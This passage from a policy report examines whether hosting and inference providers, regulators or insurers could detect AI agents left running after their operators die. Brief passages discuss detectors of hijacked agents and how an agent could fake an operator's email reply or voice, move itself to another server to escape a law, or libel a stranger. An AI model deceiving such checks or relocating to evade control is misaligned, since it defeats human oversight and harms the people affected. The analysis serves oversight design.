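When p is very small, the many accounts that aren't abandoned produce more flags than the few that are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about software that looks for hackers, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits the software's performance.

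Recent monitors of AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector that ranked attacks above other activity about 88% of the time. When it was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, the same as the share of accounts assumed here to be abandoned, one alert in 250 would be right. A simple detector based on word counts did much better, so the problem isn't hopeless.

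A detector can score well in testing and still be wrong in most of its flags when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failing agents whose flags were right at least 97% of the time in a test where 87% of the runs were failures. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of its flags would be right.

These detectors look for attacks and failures, and nobody seems to have tested one that looks for absent operators. Its false-alarm rate would depend heavily on the provider's customers. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs chosen to be difficult. For a provider, the difficult cases would be living operators who set up a reliable agent and then leave it alone.

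A provider may also be able to reduce false alarms only so far. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if some harmless cases get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag them too. Suppose 2% of living operators haven't signed in for a year and ignore every email. Their records would look the same as a dead operator's, so a check based on those records couldn't flag the dead without also flagging these 2%. To tell the two groups apart, the provider would have to try to contact them some other way.

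Contacting people before suspending their accounts is good value. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann, 2023) describes a model, developed with Pengfei Zhang, in which a platform knows only how likely a post is to be harmful and can remove it, leave it up or pay to find out. In this report's example, suspending a flagged account without a follow-up would cost the provider an average of about $1,850 in wrongful suspensions. A $5 follow-up reduces that to $93. Even a $50 follow-up would be worth it if it reduced mistaken suspensions from 5% of false alarms to 0.5%, because the total loss would fall from $3.02 to $2.61 per account.

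### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column includes the $200 a month of wasted computing and the provider's own costs, but not any harm the agents do or any losses to wrongly suspended customers.

| Change | Provider's loss per account checked | Harm it must avoid paying for, per account caught | Society's gain per account checked |
|---|---|---|---|
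| None | $3.02 | $3,780 | $2.74 |
| One account in 10,000 is abandoned | $1.29 | $16,150 | −$0.72 |
| One account in 100 is abandoned | $20.33 | $2,540 | $37.27 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | $2.08 | $2,600 | $3.68 |
| False-alarm rate of 10% | $12.46 | $15,580 | −$6.70 |
| Wrongful suspension costs $200 | $2.12 | $2,650 | $3.64 |
| Wrongful suspension costs $20,000 | $12.01 | $15,020 | −$6.25 |

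The more abandoned accounts a provider has, the more good searching for them does society, but the more it costs the provider in lost customers. A provider with many abandoned accounts therefore has less reason to search than one with hardly any, unless it has to pay for the harm those accounts cause.

The provider loses money in every row, and no other choice of p, f or W would produce a profit. When a is zero and the freed capacity earns no more than the abandoned account did, every term in the formula is a cost or zero. Better detection can only reduce the loss.

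Nobody has published measurements of p, s, f, w or H for abandoned agents. The evidence on W consists mostly of a few well-publicised mistakes, and rare disasters could dominate the average. If one wrongful suspension in 10,000 cost a provider $20 million, that would add $2,000 to W. A provider could avoid much of this risk by leaving its largest customers out of the automatic check and phoning them instead.

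A provider knows its margins and when its customers' cards expire, so it knows m and has a rough idea of T. It could estimate p by trying to reach 10,000 randomly chosen customers. At $5 each, this would cost $50,000, and if p were 0.001, the provider would find about ten abandoned accounts. That is enough for a rough estimate of p, but the provider has little reason to pay for it.

### When third parties make good enforcers

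If the provider won't search voluntarily, the law could make it pay for the harm it fails to prevent. Kraakman (1986) examined this kind of liability in *Gatekeepers* for third parties, such as accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such liability in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, and the case of abandoned agents meets some of them better than others.

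The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must fail to deter it. No penalty can deter a dead operator, but an agent that checks an empty task list every half hour hardly counts as serious misconduct. The third party must also lack enough incentive to act without legal pressure, and the provider in this example does.

Kraakman's third condition is that the third party can reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Such schemes are often weak on this point. A fraudster whose accountant refuses to help can look for a less scrupulous one, but a dead operator can't move the agent to another host. An agent that can switch between inference providers may keep running after losing one of them, but it will stop if the host switches off its only server.

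The last condition, that the third party can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, is the hardest to meet. The check costs only 5 cents, but wrongful suspensions add a dollar per account, and Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent people. A provider therefore seems well placed to stop an abandoned agent, but much less well placed to recognise one.

The operator's inability to pay strengthens the case for making someone else responsible. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that liability can't deter people beyond what they own. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 in damages as if it would cost $30,000, and so takes too little care. A dissolved company has nothing left to lose, and a dead operator can't take more care, however large the estate. Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets and some control over the risk,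 and a large provider has both.

The harm needed to justify searching also depends on the form of liability. If the provider had to pay for all the harm that abandoned agents do, whether or not it searched, searching would pay for itself only if the average harm were at least $3,780 per agent. If it had to pay only when it had failed to search properly, the threshold would fall to about $3,020, because a proper search would also protect it from claims over the 20 accounts it missed. The general reason, as Shavell explains, is that a party that takes proper care escapes this second kind of liability entirely.

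A rule that punishes only the failure to monitor also eases the cautious lawyer's worry that looking for problems creates liability, so a company has much less reason to avoid looking. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) summarises work by Jennifer Arlen, who identified the same problem for companies that are automatically liable for their employees' misconduct.

Making providers pay can also do harm. In Hua and Spier's model, a platform that faces too much liability searches too much, because it ignores what the blocked firms lose. A hosting provider facing very large claims might similarly suspend anyone who seemed quiet. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) adds that sellers may invest less in safety once the platform shares the liability, although liability also encourages platforms to screen sellers who can't pay. Living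 operators might likewise leave their agents unattended more often if they expected the provider to deal with any trouble.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) makes a broader objection, that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is hard to prove. For abandoned agents, at least some alternatives look cheaper.

### Which remedy changes which quantity

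One alternative is to make providers refund whatever they charge after an operator dies. If refunds were certain, the provider would lose the $200 it spent serving the agent each month it failed to notice the death. Searching would then gain it $2.74 per account, the same as society's gain in the example. Searching would still pay for itself if the provider expected to refund at least 13 of the 24 monthly payments.

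Other remedies act on other parts of the formula:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Liability for harm, or an insurer that charges the provider for the risk | Raises a |
| Refunds of payments taken after the operator's death | Lower m, and can make it negative |
| Repeated identity checks, or comparison with death and company registers | Raise s and lower f, but raise c |
| More thorough follow-up | Lowers w, but raises k |
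| Pauses and saved copies instead of deletion | Lower W |
| Card networks that stop a dead customer's payments sooner | Lower T, with no search by the provider |
| Agent software that stops unless the operator checks in | Lowers p, with no search by the provider |
| A fine for not searching | Adds a cost of doing nothing, which must exceed $3.02 per account |

Combining remedies can help a lot, but only if one of them deals with the lost margin. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a cost of $200 per wrongful suspension, the provider would still need each account caught to save it about $2,490 in payments for harm to break even. If it could also resell the freed capacity at the same margin, it would need to save only $86 per account.

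## Could regulation make providers search?

Regulators have dealt with companies that kept charging people who had stopped using a service or had died. The best-documented cases involve game consoles, life insurance and banking. The companies generally had the records to identify these customers, or could easily get those records, but acting on them would have cost money.

### Players who had stopped playing

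In September 2018, the charity Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* traces the CMA's investigation of gaming memberships to this complaint. According to the CMA's *Online console video gaming* (2019), the investigation opened in April 2019 and covered Microsoft's Xbox, Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo Switch. One of the CMA's concerns was that people might not realise they were still paying for memberships they no longer used.

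Like Netflix's inactive subscribers, those members were probably very profitable. Nintendo responded by no longer making automatic renewal the default. The other two companies agreed in 2022 to look for inactive members, on terms set out in Microsoft's *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority* and Sony's *Undertaking to the Competition and Markets Authority*. Each had to email anyone who had been inactive for 12 months, email again six months later, and stop charging after another six months without activity. The two agreements differ in other respects:

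| | Microsoft | Sony |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as inactive | Not logging in, or otherwise making no active use of the membership | Not logging in |
| How often the company must look | Every day for at least three years | Once, after which it must consider doing it again |
| What it keeps after billing stops | Game achievements and length of membership, for 12 months | Saved games and purchase rights, for at least six months |

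Both companies had 60 working days to identify everyone who had already been inactive for a year, so finding these people can't have been very hard. Microsoft also had to stop billing players it had permanently banned, who should have been even easier to find.

The case took three years. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and Violation Tracker UK, a database of corporate penalties, lists Sony's penalty as £0. But TechRadar's *PlayStation Plus and Nintendo Switch Online get major pro-consumer update* reported that Microsoft's changes for inactive members would start in the UK and soon apply worldwide. Both companies had to tell the CMA how many members they emailed and how many they stopped charging. The CMA doesn't seem to have published the numbers, so it is hard to say how much money the agreements saved members.

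The same timetable would save the estate nothing in the earlier example of the $300-a-month agent. If the operator last signed in on the day of their death, the payments would stop 24 months later, just as the card expired, and the estate would have paid the full $7,200. Microsoft's definition of inactivity would work even less well, because an agent that wakes every half hour is arguably using the account, so the 24 months might never begin. Sony's definition fits better, provided the agent can't log in by itself.

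### Insurers that used death records selectively

American life insurers can check their customers against the Death Master File, a list of deaths compiled by the Social Security Administration. They have a strong reason to do so for annuities, which pay the customer an income until death, because an insurer that misses a death keeps paying. For life insurance, they have a reason not to check, because they pay only when somebody tells them the customer has died.

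Around 2011, state regulators found that several large insurers were using the list to stop annuity payments but not to find life insurance customers who had died. Many beneficiaries didn't know the policies existed, so they never claimed. Some policies also allowed the insurer to take missed premiums out of the policy's savings. After a customer's death, the insurer could collect premiums this way until the savings ran out, then cancel the policy. Much the same thing happens when an agent uses up its dead operator's prepaid credit, although the operator's family loses far less.

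The insurers had a reasonable legal defence. Their contracts required the beneficiary to send proof of death, and in 2012 an Ohio appeals court held in *Andrews v. Nationwide* that the insurer had no duty to search for deaths. The states had to create that duty. In 2011, the National Council of Insurance Legislators published a model law that required insurers to compare their policies with the list at least twice a year. After a match, the insurer had 90 days to make a good-faith effort to confirm the death and look for the beneficiaries. Many states adopted some version of this law.

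In 2016, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that 25 insurers had agreed to pay more than $7.5 billion in overdue death benefits. Most of that came from audits and settlements rather than the new laws. The states had an unusually good reason to pursue insurers, because when an insurer can't find a beneficiary, the money goes to a state treasury, which holds it until someone claims it. Some states also hired auditors who kept a percentage of what they found.

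Nobody has a comparable stake in finding abandoned hosting accounts. A government could create one by requiring providers to refund payments taken after an operator's death and to turn over undeliverable refunds as unclaimed property. But the sums would be much smaller. An auditor who took 10% of a $7,200 refund would earn $720, which might not cover the cost of proving when the operator died.

Death records would be very useful to a provider if it could match them to its customers. The Social Security Administration has said that it later corrects less than a third of 1% of the roughly three million death reports a year. That is at most 10,000 errors a year in a population of about 340 million, or about three living people in every 100,000. By comparison, the automatic check of account records in the earlier example wrongly flagged 999 out of 100,000 customers.

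The main difficulty would be matching customers to death records. A life insurer knows its customers' dates of birth and Social Security numbers, but a hosting provider may know only a name, an email address and a payment card. Shared names would cause more false alarms than errors in the government's records. American law also restricts access to records of deaths in the last three years. To see them, a company must show that it is preventing fraud, or that it has a business purpose based on a law, a rule or a duty to look after someone else's money. A hosting provider would probably qualify if it had a legal duty to search, but might not if it were acting on its own initiative.

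### Banks that kept charging the dead

Australia's banks and fund managers often knew that the customers they were charging had died. In April 2018, a public inquiry into the country's financial industry heard that an adviser in the Commonwealth Bank group had kept charging a client for more than ten years after the client died. Later that year, the inquiry heard that the wealth manager AMP had deducted life insurance premiums from the retirement accounts of about 4,600 dead customers. AMP said it was refunding A$1.3 million, or about A$280 per customer.

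The companies gained from these charges, but each charge was small, and it isn't clear that many employees deliberately chose to keep them. Computers took the money automatically, and somebody had to act to stop it. The same is true when a server is billed to a stored card.

Australian law already prohibited charging for services that a company couldn't provide, so no new duty to search was needed. In 2023, the Federal Court ordered companies in the AMP group to pay A$24 million for charging more than 2,000 customers after learning that they had died. Six large financial firms also paid or offered about A$4.7 billion to customers who had received bad advice or paid for advice they never got, though nearly all of those customers were alive.

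Even this didn't solve the problem. In September 2025, the bank ANZ agreed to a A$35 million penalty for failing to refund fees to thousands of dead customers and for responding too slowly to their families. Most of those failures happened after the inquiry published its final report in February 2019, when ANZ almost certainly knew that the public cared about this.

The Australian cases suggest that a regulator should start by making providers respond properly when someone reports a death. An executor may write to a support address that has no connection to the billing system, or the provider's employee may ask for a password that only the dead customer knew. Fixing these problems would be much cheaper than searching, and it would help when the family knew about the account, though not when a freelancer's family had never heard of the agent.

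### New subscription rules

Britain and the European Union are introducing rules that could make automatic renewal less profitable. The British rules are much closer to taking effect.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires companies to remind subscribers roughly every six months that they will have to pay again unless they cancel, and to give them a straightforward way to cancel. If a company fails to send a reminder, the customer can cancel for that reason and may be entitled to a refund.

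In August 2026, the government announced that the rules would start in January 2027. The start had already been delayed twice, but TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* describes the new date as earlier than businesses had expected. Mann (2026), in *UK PM plans end to 'subscription traps'*, gives the government's estimate that consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, at an average of £14 a month per subscription. Those figures imply about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the 155 million in the country.

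The details are in *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*, a draft still waiting for Parliament's approval in early December. The rules will apply only to contracts made from 1 January 2027. If an operator signed up in 2026 and dies in 2030, these rules will never have required the provider to send a reminder.

The rules also leave out business customers. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*, a commercial guide, cites draft government guidance that limits the rules to people acting wholly or mainly outside their business. A hobbyist who rents a server to run an agent would probably qualify, although this is less clear for a metered account with no fixed renewal date. A freelancer who runs the same agent for clients wouldn't qualify, and neither would any company.

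Even when the law covers a hobbyist, a reminder won't help after they die. The law treats silence as consent to continue, so the provider can send an email every six months and keep charging. A rule that ended the subscription unless the customer renewed it would work much better. In Einav and colleagues' simulations, such a rule removed nearly half of the revenue from inattention.

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closer to requiring active consent, but only when a free trial becomes a paid subscription. The European Commission announced it on 11 November (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). A company would have to remind customers before a free trial ended and get their active agreement before charging them (Nordqvist, *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*, 2026). This would prevent the surprise bills that AWS customers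 get after a forgotten free trial. Other articles of the proposal cover ending contracts and reminders about automatic renewals.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after becoming law, so nothing will change before late 2027. Like the British rules, it concerns business dealings with consumers, but its penalties are much heavier than those in the gaming case. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.

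A dissolved company's account would therefore be outside both sets of rules. There is a case for treating large businesses differently, because they can employ people to check their bills. That reason doesn't apply to a dissolved company, or to a consultant who works alone and is in much the same position as a consumer.

### Identifying cloud customers

Rules specific to computing have mostly concerned who the customers are. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer check for American companies that rent out computing. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one about foreign hackers that President Trump signed in January 2021 and one about AI that President Biden signed in October 2023.

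The proposal would require providers to verify each foreign customer's identity and collect their name, address, email address, phone number, payment details and IP addresses. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that customers might move to foreign competitors.

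Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the department still had a legal basis for the identity checks, but it seems not to have issued a final rule.

The proposal wouldn't have done much about abandoned agents, because an identity check at sign-up doesn't reveal a later death. It would have required a full check only for foreigners. It also probably left out companies that sell only model calls, because it defined the service as computing on which customers can run software they choose. It would have helped mainly indirectly, because a verified name and address are easier to match with a register of deaths or companies.

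*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious case for regulating AI through the companies that supply its computing. It proposes that these companies keep models and equipment secure, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules against customers who break them. It also argues that providers can learn a lot from billing and usage data without reading what customers store.

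Heim and colleagues focus mainly on training the most advanced models. That takes so much computing that a provider could concentrate on a handful of customers and spend thousands of dollars checking each one. But there may be 100 abandoned agents among 100,000 small accounts, and checking every account that thoroughly would cost more than the agents waste. The record-keeping argument applies much better to abandoned agents, since sign-in dates are exactly this kind of record.

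There seems to be no law or bill that would require providers to look for agents whose operators have gone. California and Singapore have addressed responsibility for agents, but their measures are mainly useful when there is somebody to hold responsible. Since January 2026, California has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A host that only rents out the server may not count as a developer or user. In the same month, Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to make particular people accountable for what their agents do, which an operator who has died can't follow.

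### What a duty to search could look like

A rule requiring providers to search would have to specify what triggers a check, what happens if the operator doesn't answer, what protection the provider gets, and what the penalty is for not complying.

A rule should require a check when the operator has gone silent, rather than when the machine is idle. For example, a provider might have to contact any operator who had shown no sign of life for six months. Use of the service through an automated key wouldn't count as a sign of life, since an agent can do that. A report of a death, or a register entry showing that the operator's company had dissolved, could trigger a check sooner. Companies are easier to check, at least in Britain, where the official register publishes their status for free and a provider could automatically compare its customer list against it.

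The provider would send several messages over the next three months, at least one of them by phone or post. If nobody answered, it would pause the account and stop charging. It would keep a copy of the server for 12 months, the same length of time that Microsoft keeps a player's achievements. At the storage price used earlier, this would cost $12 for a 20-gigabyte machine. For the $300-a-month agent, payments would stop after nine months instead of 24, saving the estate $4,500.

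The costs depend mainly on how many living operators ignore their messages. The provider with 100,000 accounts has 100 abandoned ones. If 2% of its living operators stayed silent until an employee followed up, the employee would have to chase about 2,100 accounts at $5 each, or $10,500. If 5% of the living operators in that group still couldn't be reached, the provider would wrongly pause about 100 accounts. A pause is much less harmful than a deletion, so at $200 each, these mistakes would add $20,000.

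If the check caught all 100 abandoned agents and stopped them 15 months early, it would save $300,000 in computing. The net gain would be about $270,000, before counting losses to customers whose accounts the provider paused by mistake. The scheme would be worthwhile if those customers lost less than about $2,700 each on average. The provider would still be about $180,000 worse off, mostly from lost margin, so it wouldn't adopt the scheme voluntarily.

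Lawmakers could fairly easily protect a provider from liability for pausing an account, as long as the provider followed the required steps. Large providers' contracts already give them most of this protection, so small hosts would benefit more. The protection should cover pausing but not deletion, and a provider that ignores a customer's reply should lose it. Otherwise it would also protect a company that rejected a customer's documents and closed the account anyway, as Seuros says AWS did. In Europe, a legal duty would also give providers a clear basis in data protection law for using sign-in dates this way.

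A fine would have to outweigh the $180,000. The provider in the example has a turnover of $360 million a year, so a fine of 6% would be $21.6 million. Even if the regulator caught only one offender in 100, the expected fine would be $216,000, which is enough. But a very large fine, like very heavy liability, might make providers too quick to pause accounts. The American model law for life insurers sensibly guards against this by penalising insurers for a general practice of not searching rather than for one missed death.

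A regulator could also start by requiring large hosts and inference providers to publish how many paying accounts have shown no sign of a human operator for a year. Microsoft had to include the number of members already inactive for a year in its first report to the CMA. The providers' figures would give regulators some idea of the size of the problem before they decided whether to require anything more. Not all of the accounts counted would be abandoned, but checking a random sample could show roughly how many were.

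Public comparisons can also change how hosts behave. Korczyński and Noroozian (2023), in *Security Reputation Metrics*, describe how Dutch authorities used measurements of abuse at hosting providers to push the market towards better security. Such comparisons would probably be less effective for abandoned accounts, since few people choose a host based on how it treats customers who have died.

### Small hosts, foreign hosts and quiet customers

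The duty would be hardest on cheap hosts. If a host makes $1 a month on a $5 server, a $5 follow-up uses up five months of its margin. The law could exempt hosts with few customers or accounts below a certain price. This would leave some agents unchecked, because an agent's own server can be very cheap when the heavy computing happens elsewhere. However, the inference provider would still have to check the account it holds for the customer, and an agent can do little without access to a model.

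Regulators would also have trouble finding all the companies. Korczyński and Noroozian note that nobody maintains an authoritative list of hosting providers, even for a single country, and that many small firms resell servers from larger ones. The larger firm may see a reseller sign in every day without knowing that one of the reseller's customers has died. The duty should therefore fall on whichever company bills the operator.

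Another objection is that customers will move to countries without such rules. This is a smaller problem here than for laws against fraud, because dead operators can't move their agents, and most living ones would probably rather answer an email twice a year than move a working server abroad. An agent with its own money and the ability to rent a new server could move itself, and a national law could do little to stop it, but such agents seem to be rare so far.

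The objection about surveillance depends on what counts as proof that the operator is still there. Sign-in dates reveal very little, and a duty to check them isn't the general monitoring for illegal activity that EU law forbids. An identity check is much more intrusive. It could expose a journalist or dissident who has good reasons to rent a server under another name, and it would create another store of identity documents for hackers to steal.

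A provider only needs to know that a person is present, not who they are. An agent could fake an email reply, or even a phone call with a convincing artificial voice. A better test would be a passkey, a way of signing in that can require a fingerprint or face scan on the operator's own phone. The scan stays on the phone, so the provider learns only that it succeeded. An agent on a rented server would find this hard to fake unless its operator had deliberately given it another way to sign in. Operators who lose their phones would need a slower alternative.

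The most persuasive objection is that accounts in legitimate use could look abandoned. Some services are meant to run for years without attention. A volunteer may keep an archive online, a scientist may leave an agent collecting weather data, and a family may want a dead relative's website to stay up. An operator may also be ill, in prison or at sea when the messages arrive.

The law could let an operator name a second person for the provider to contact, or prepay for a fixed period during which the provider wouldn't check. A second contact would especially help people who work alone, since their provider currently has nobody else to ask. The prepaid period should last no more than perhaps three years, because an operator might otherwise exempt an agent for decades. If the provider paused a public archive, it could replace the home page with a notice explaining why and inviting visitors to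 get in touch. A visitor who knew the operator might then tell the provider whether the operator was still alive.

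## Could insurers make providers search?

An insurer can use its contracts to make providers search for abandoned customers, whereas a regulator would need legal authority. The insurer could charge lower premiums to providers that search, or refuse to cover those that don't. Whether it would do either depends on whether abandoned customers cost it money.

### How insurers change what their customers do

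Liability insurance pays when the policyholder owes someone else compensation. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways liability insurers influence their customers: pricing, choice of customers, contract terms, claims handling, safety advice, research and dealings with regulators.

An insurer might offer a hosting provider a discount for contacting customers who had gone silent, or make doing so a condition of the policy. It could inspect how well the provider did this, and refuse to pay a claim if the provider hadn't done it. Insurers often accept the answers on application forms and check them closely only after a claim, so a provider that had lied about searching could lose its cover when it needed it.

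Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can regulate safety better than governments in some areas. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer saves money whenever it prevents a loss, whereas a government inspector who misses a hazard doesn't have to pay for the accident. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less and take business from its rivals.

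Their evidence, in a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, is mostly examples. Car insurers often gave 20% off to drivers who fitted an anti-theft transmitter, which also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. Pollution insurers sent engineers to see how landfills were built. The best evidence that insurance reduced harm comes from workplace injury insurance, where basing premiums on each employer's record seems to have improved safety, especially at larger firms.

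The main objection is that insurance also makes people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore asks whether there is less harm with insurance than without it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors whose criticisms Trout discusses, doubt that insurers often achieve this. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because the work is already done. A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, encourages care only because that part isn't insured.

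The critics can also point to some insurers that have underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide damaging information. One study of insurance against employees' lawsuits found that insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid being sued, rather than how to run a healthier workplace.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that whether insurance reduces harm depends on the type of risk. Insurance seems to reduce large pollution accidents, such as leaking storage tanks. Its benefit for small, frequent pollution is weak at best, and it may make that pollution worse. Insurers also put much less effort into small policies. The harm from an abandoned agent that sends spam or insults a stranger is much closer to the small, frequent kind.

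### Insurers that scan for trouble

The closest working example of insurers searching is in cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and similar incidents. Some cyber insurers scan their customers' systems from the internet for outdated software and other openings an attacker could use, and warn customers about what they find. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an insurance industry body, describes how insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software in March 2024 and advised them how to fix it.

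Insurers say this works. In 2020, the insurer Corvus announced that ransomware had fallen from 26% of all its claims to 9% of claims on new policies since it introduced an improved scan, according to a news story republished by Privacy Ninja. The 65% drop is Corvus's own figure, and it is a weak test of the warnings because the new policies were at most a few months old. Corvus also sent the scan results with its quotes, so the results may have influenced which companies bought a policy, which could explain some of the improvement. Ransomware's share of claims could also have fallen because other claims rose.

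Scanning predicts fairly well which customers will claim. In a 2024 study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the fifth of companies with the weakest security were almost seven times as likely to claim as the fifth with the strongest (Risk & Insurance, *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights*, 2024). But the study suggested that insurers save money by dropping the riskiest companies, which could reduce claims relative to premiums by up to 16% (Carrier Management, 2024). This would help the insurer without making the rejected companies any safer.

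According to an earlier report by Gallagher Re, even the best schemes for warning customers about new threats get an active response from fewer than 25% of customers. An abandoned customer would never respond, but an insurer would be warning the provider, which has staff to read its messages.

The best independent evidence comes from Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, whose work Pain and Romanosky summarise. Ning studied cyber policies sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022, along with companies' questionnaire answers and security scores from outside scans. The answers helped predict which applicants got cover, while the scan scores did not. The scores also had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers mostly limited their risk by capping how much they would pay.

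Ning found no sign that companies became riskier after buying insurance, which is some evidence against the moral hazard objection. But the study didn't test whether warnings prevented claims, and no independent study seems to have done so.

Conditions for getting a policy may have more effect than warnings afterwards. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested in their defences to apply for cover. Sophos sells such defences, and companies may exaggerate in surveys, but the result fits Ning's finding that insurers rely on what applicants tell them. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) concludes that most policies still encourage companies to manage the consequences of an attack rather than prevent it.

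An insurer would have to ask a hosting provider about abandoned customers, because an outside scan wouldn't reveal sign-in dates or billing records. Adding a question about customers who have gone silent to the application form would cost almost nothing, but an insurer would do it only if it thought the answer helped predict claims.

### Cover for AI agents in late 2026

The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers used to deal with AI mostly through ordinary policies that didn't mention it. Many are now excluding it. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against injuring people or damaging property. The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained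 model that can create "content or responses", so it would include the model behind an AI agent.

One of the forms also excludes "personal and advertising injury", according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). That category normally includes libel, so a company with this exclusion might have no cover for an attack like the one MJ Rathbun published.

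By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to reporting cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS, a think tank, calls this "regulating by withdrawal". The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers go further than Verisk's forms and exclude any loss that involves AI. But cyber policies and technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in a technology company's work, may still pay for some AI losses, according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm.

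A few newer companies sell cover specifically for AI. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, that covers leaked data and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements. Traditional insurers back the policy, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

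AIUC combines its insurance with a standard called AIUC-1, which has about 50 requirements. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take certain steps to get certified. According to AgentCertified, a website about certifying agents, one of those steps is apparently to provide evidence of a named senior owner for the agent. The company must also keep records of what the agent does and let the insurer see them if there is a claim.

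A named owner would help when an agent keeps running after its engineer leaves the company, provided somebody updates the name. It would help less with agents the company has forgotten, because nobody would submit them for certification. The security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions a certificate covers. To find forgotten agents, a company would need an inventory of everything it runs, and no insurer seems to have published a requirement for one.

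AIUC has recommended something close to a regular check that somebody still wants the agent. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC proposed that institutions document an "accountable deployment or continued-use decision" for their riskier uses of AI. If somebody had to repeat that decision every year, an agent without an operator would soon be noticed. But this is advice to financial institutions, and there is no sign that AIUC requires it for cover.

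### The operator who holds no policy

All these requirements depend on a policyholder who can meet them. A dead operator's policy will normally lapse within about a year, because nobody completes the renewal form. The insurer may notice the missing form, but it has no reason to find out whether the agent is still running. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so the insurer's risk mostly ends when the policy does, even if the agent later libels somebody.

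The victim's own insurer doesn't have much influence either. It might pay for the victim's loss and then try to recover the money from the provider, but it would need the same legal grounds the victim would need.

The provider's insurer cares only about losses the provider would have to pay for. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe the same limit in car insurance, where an insurer that covers only a driver's own injuries has no incentive to account for the people the driver might hit. For the same reason, the life insurers checked death records to stop annuity payments but not to pay death benefits.

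The law currently holds hosts liable for little of the harm done by agents they don't know are harmful. Suppose one abandoned agent in 100 causes $50,000 of harm, an average of $500 per agent, and the provider is liable for a tenth of it. In the earlier example, searching found 80 abandoned agents and left the provider about $302,000 worse off. Finding them would save the insurer $4,000. Even if the insurer passed all of this on as a discount, the provider would recover little more than 1% of its loss. If the provider were liable for all the harm, the saving would rise to $40,000, or about 13% of the loss.

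An insurer might even prefer that the provider didn't search, because a search could lead the provider to cut off a customer by mistake, and a technology errors-and-omissions policy might also cover that customer's claim. Contracts limit such claims, but a customer who has lost a server is more likely to sue than a stranger who was harmed by an agent and can't tell which company hosts it.

Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report about AI policy in California, write that insurance "likely will not work without liability". This seems right for abandoned agents, because an insurer can pass on an incentive the law has already created but has no reason to pay for a search that saves it no money.

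### If providers owed more

Greater liability would give insurers something to work with, but they might pass on only part of the incentive. For each abandoned account it catches, an insured provider gains:

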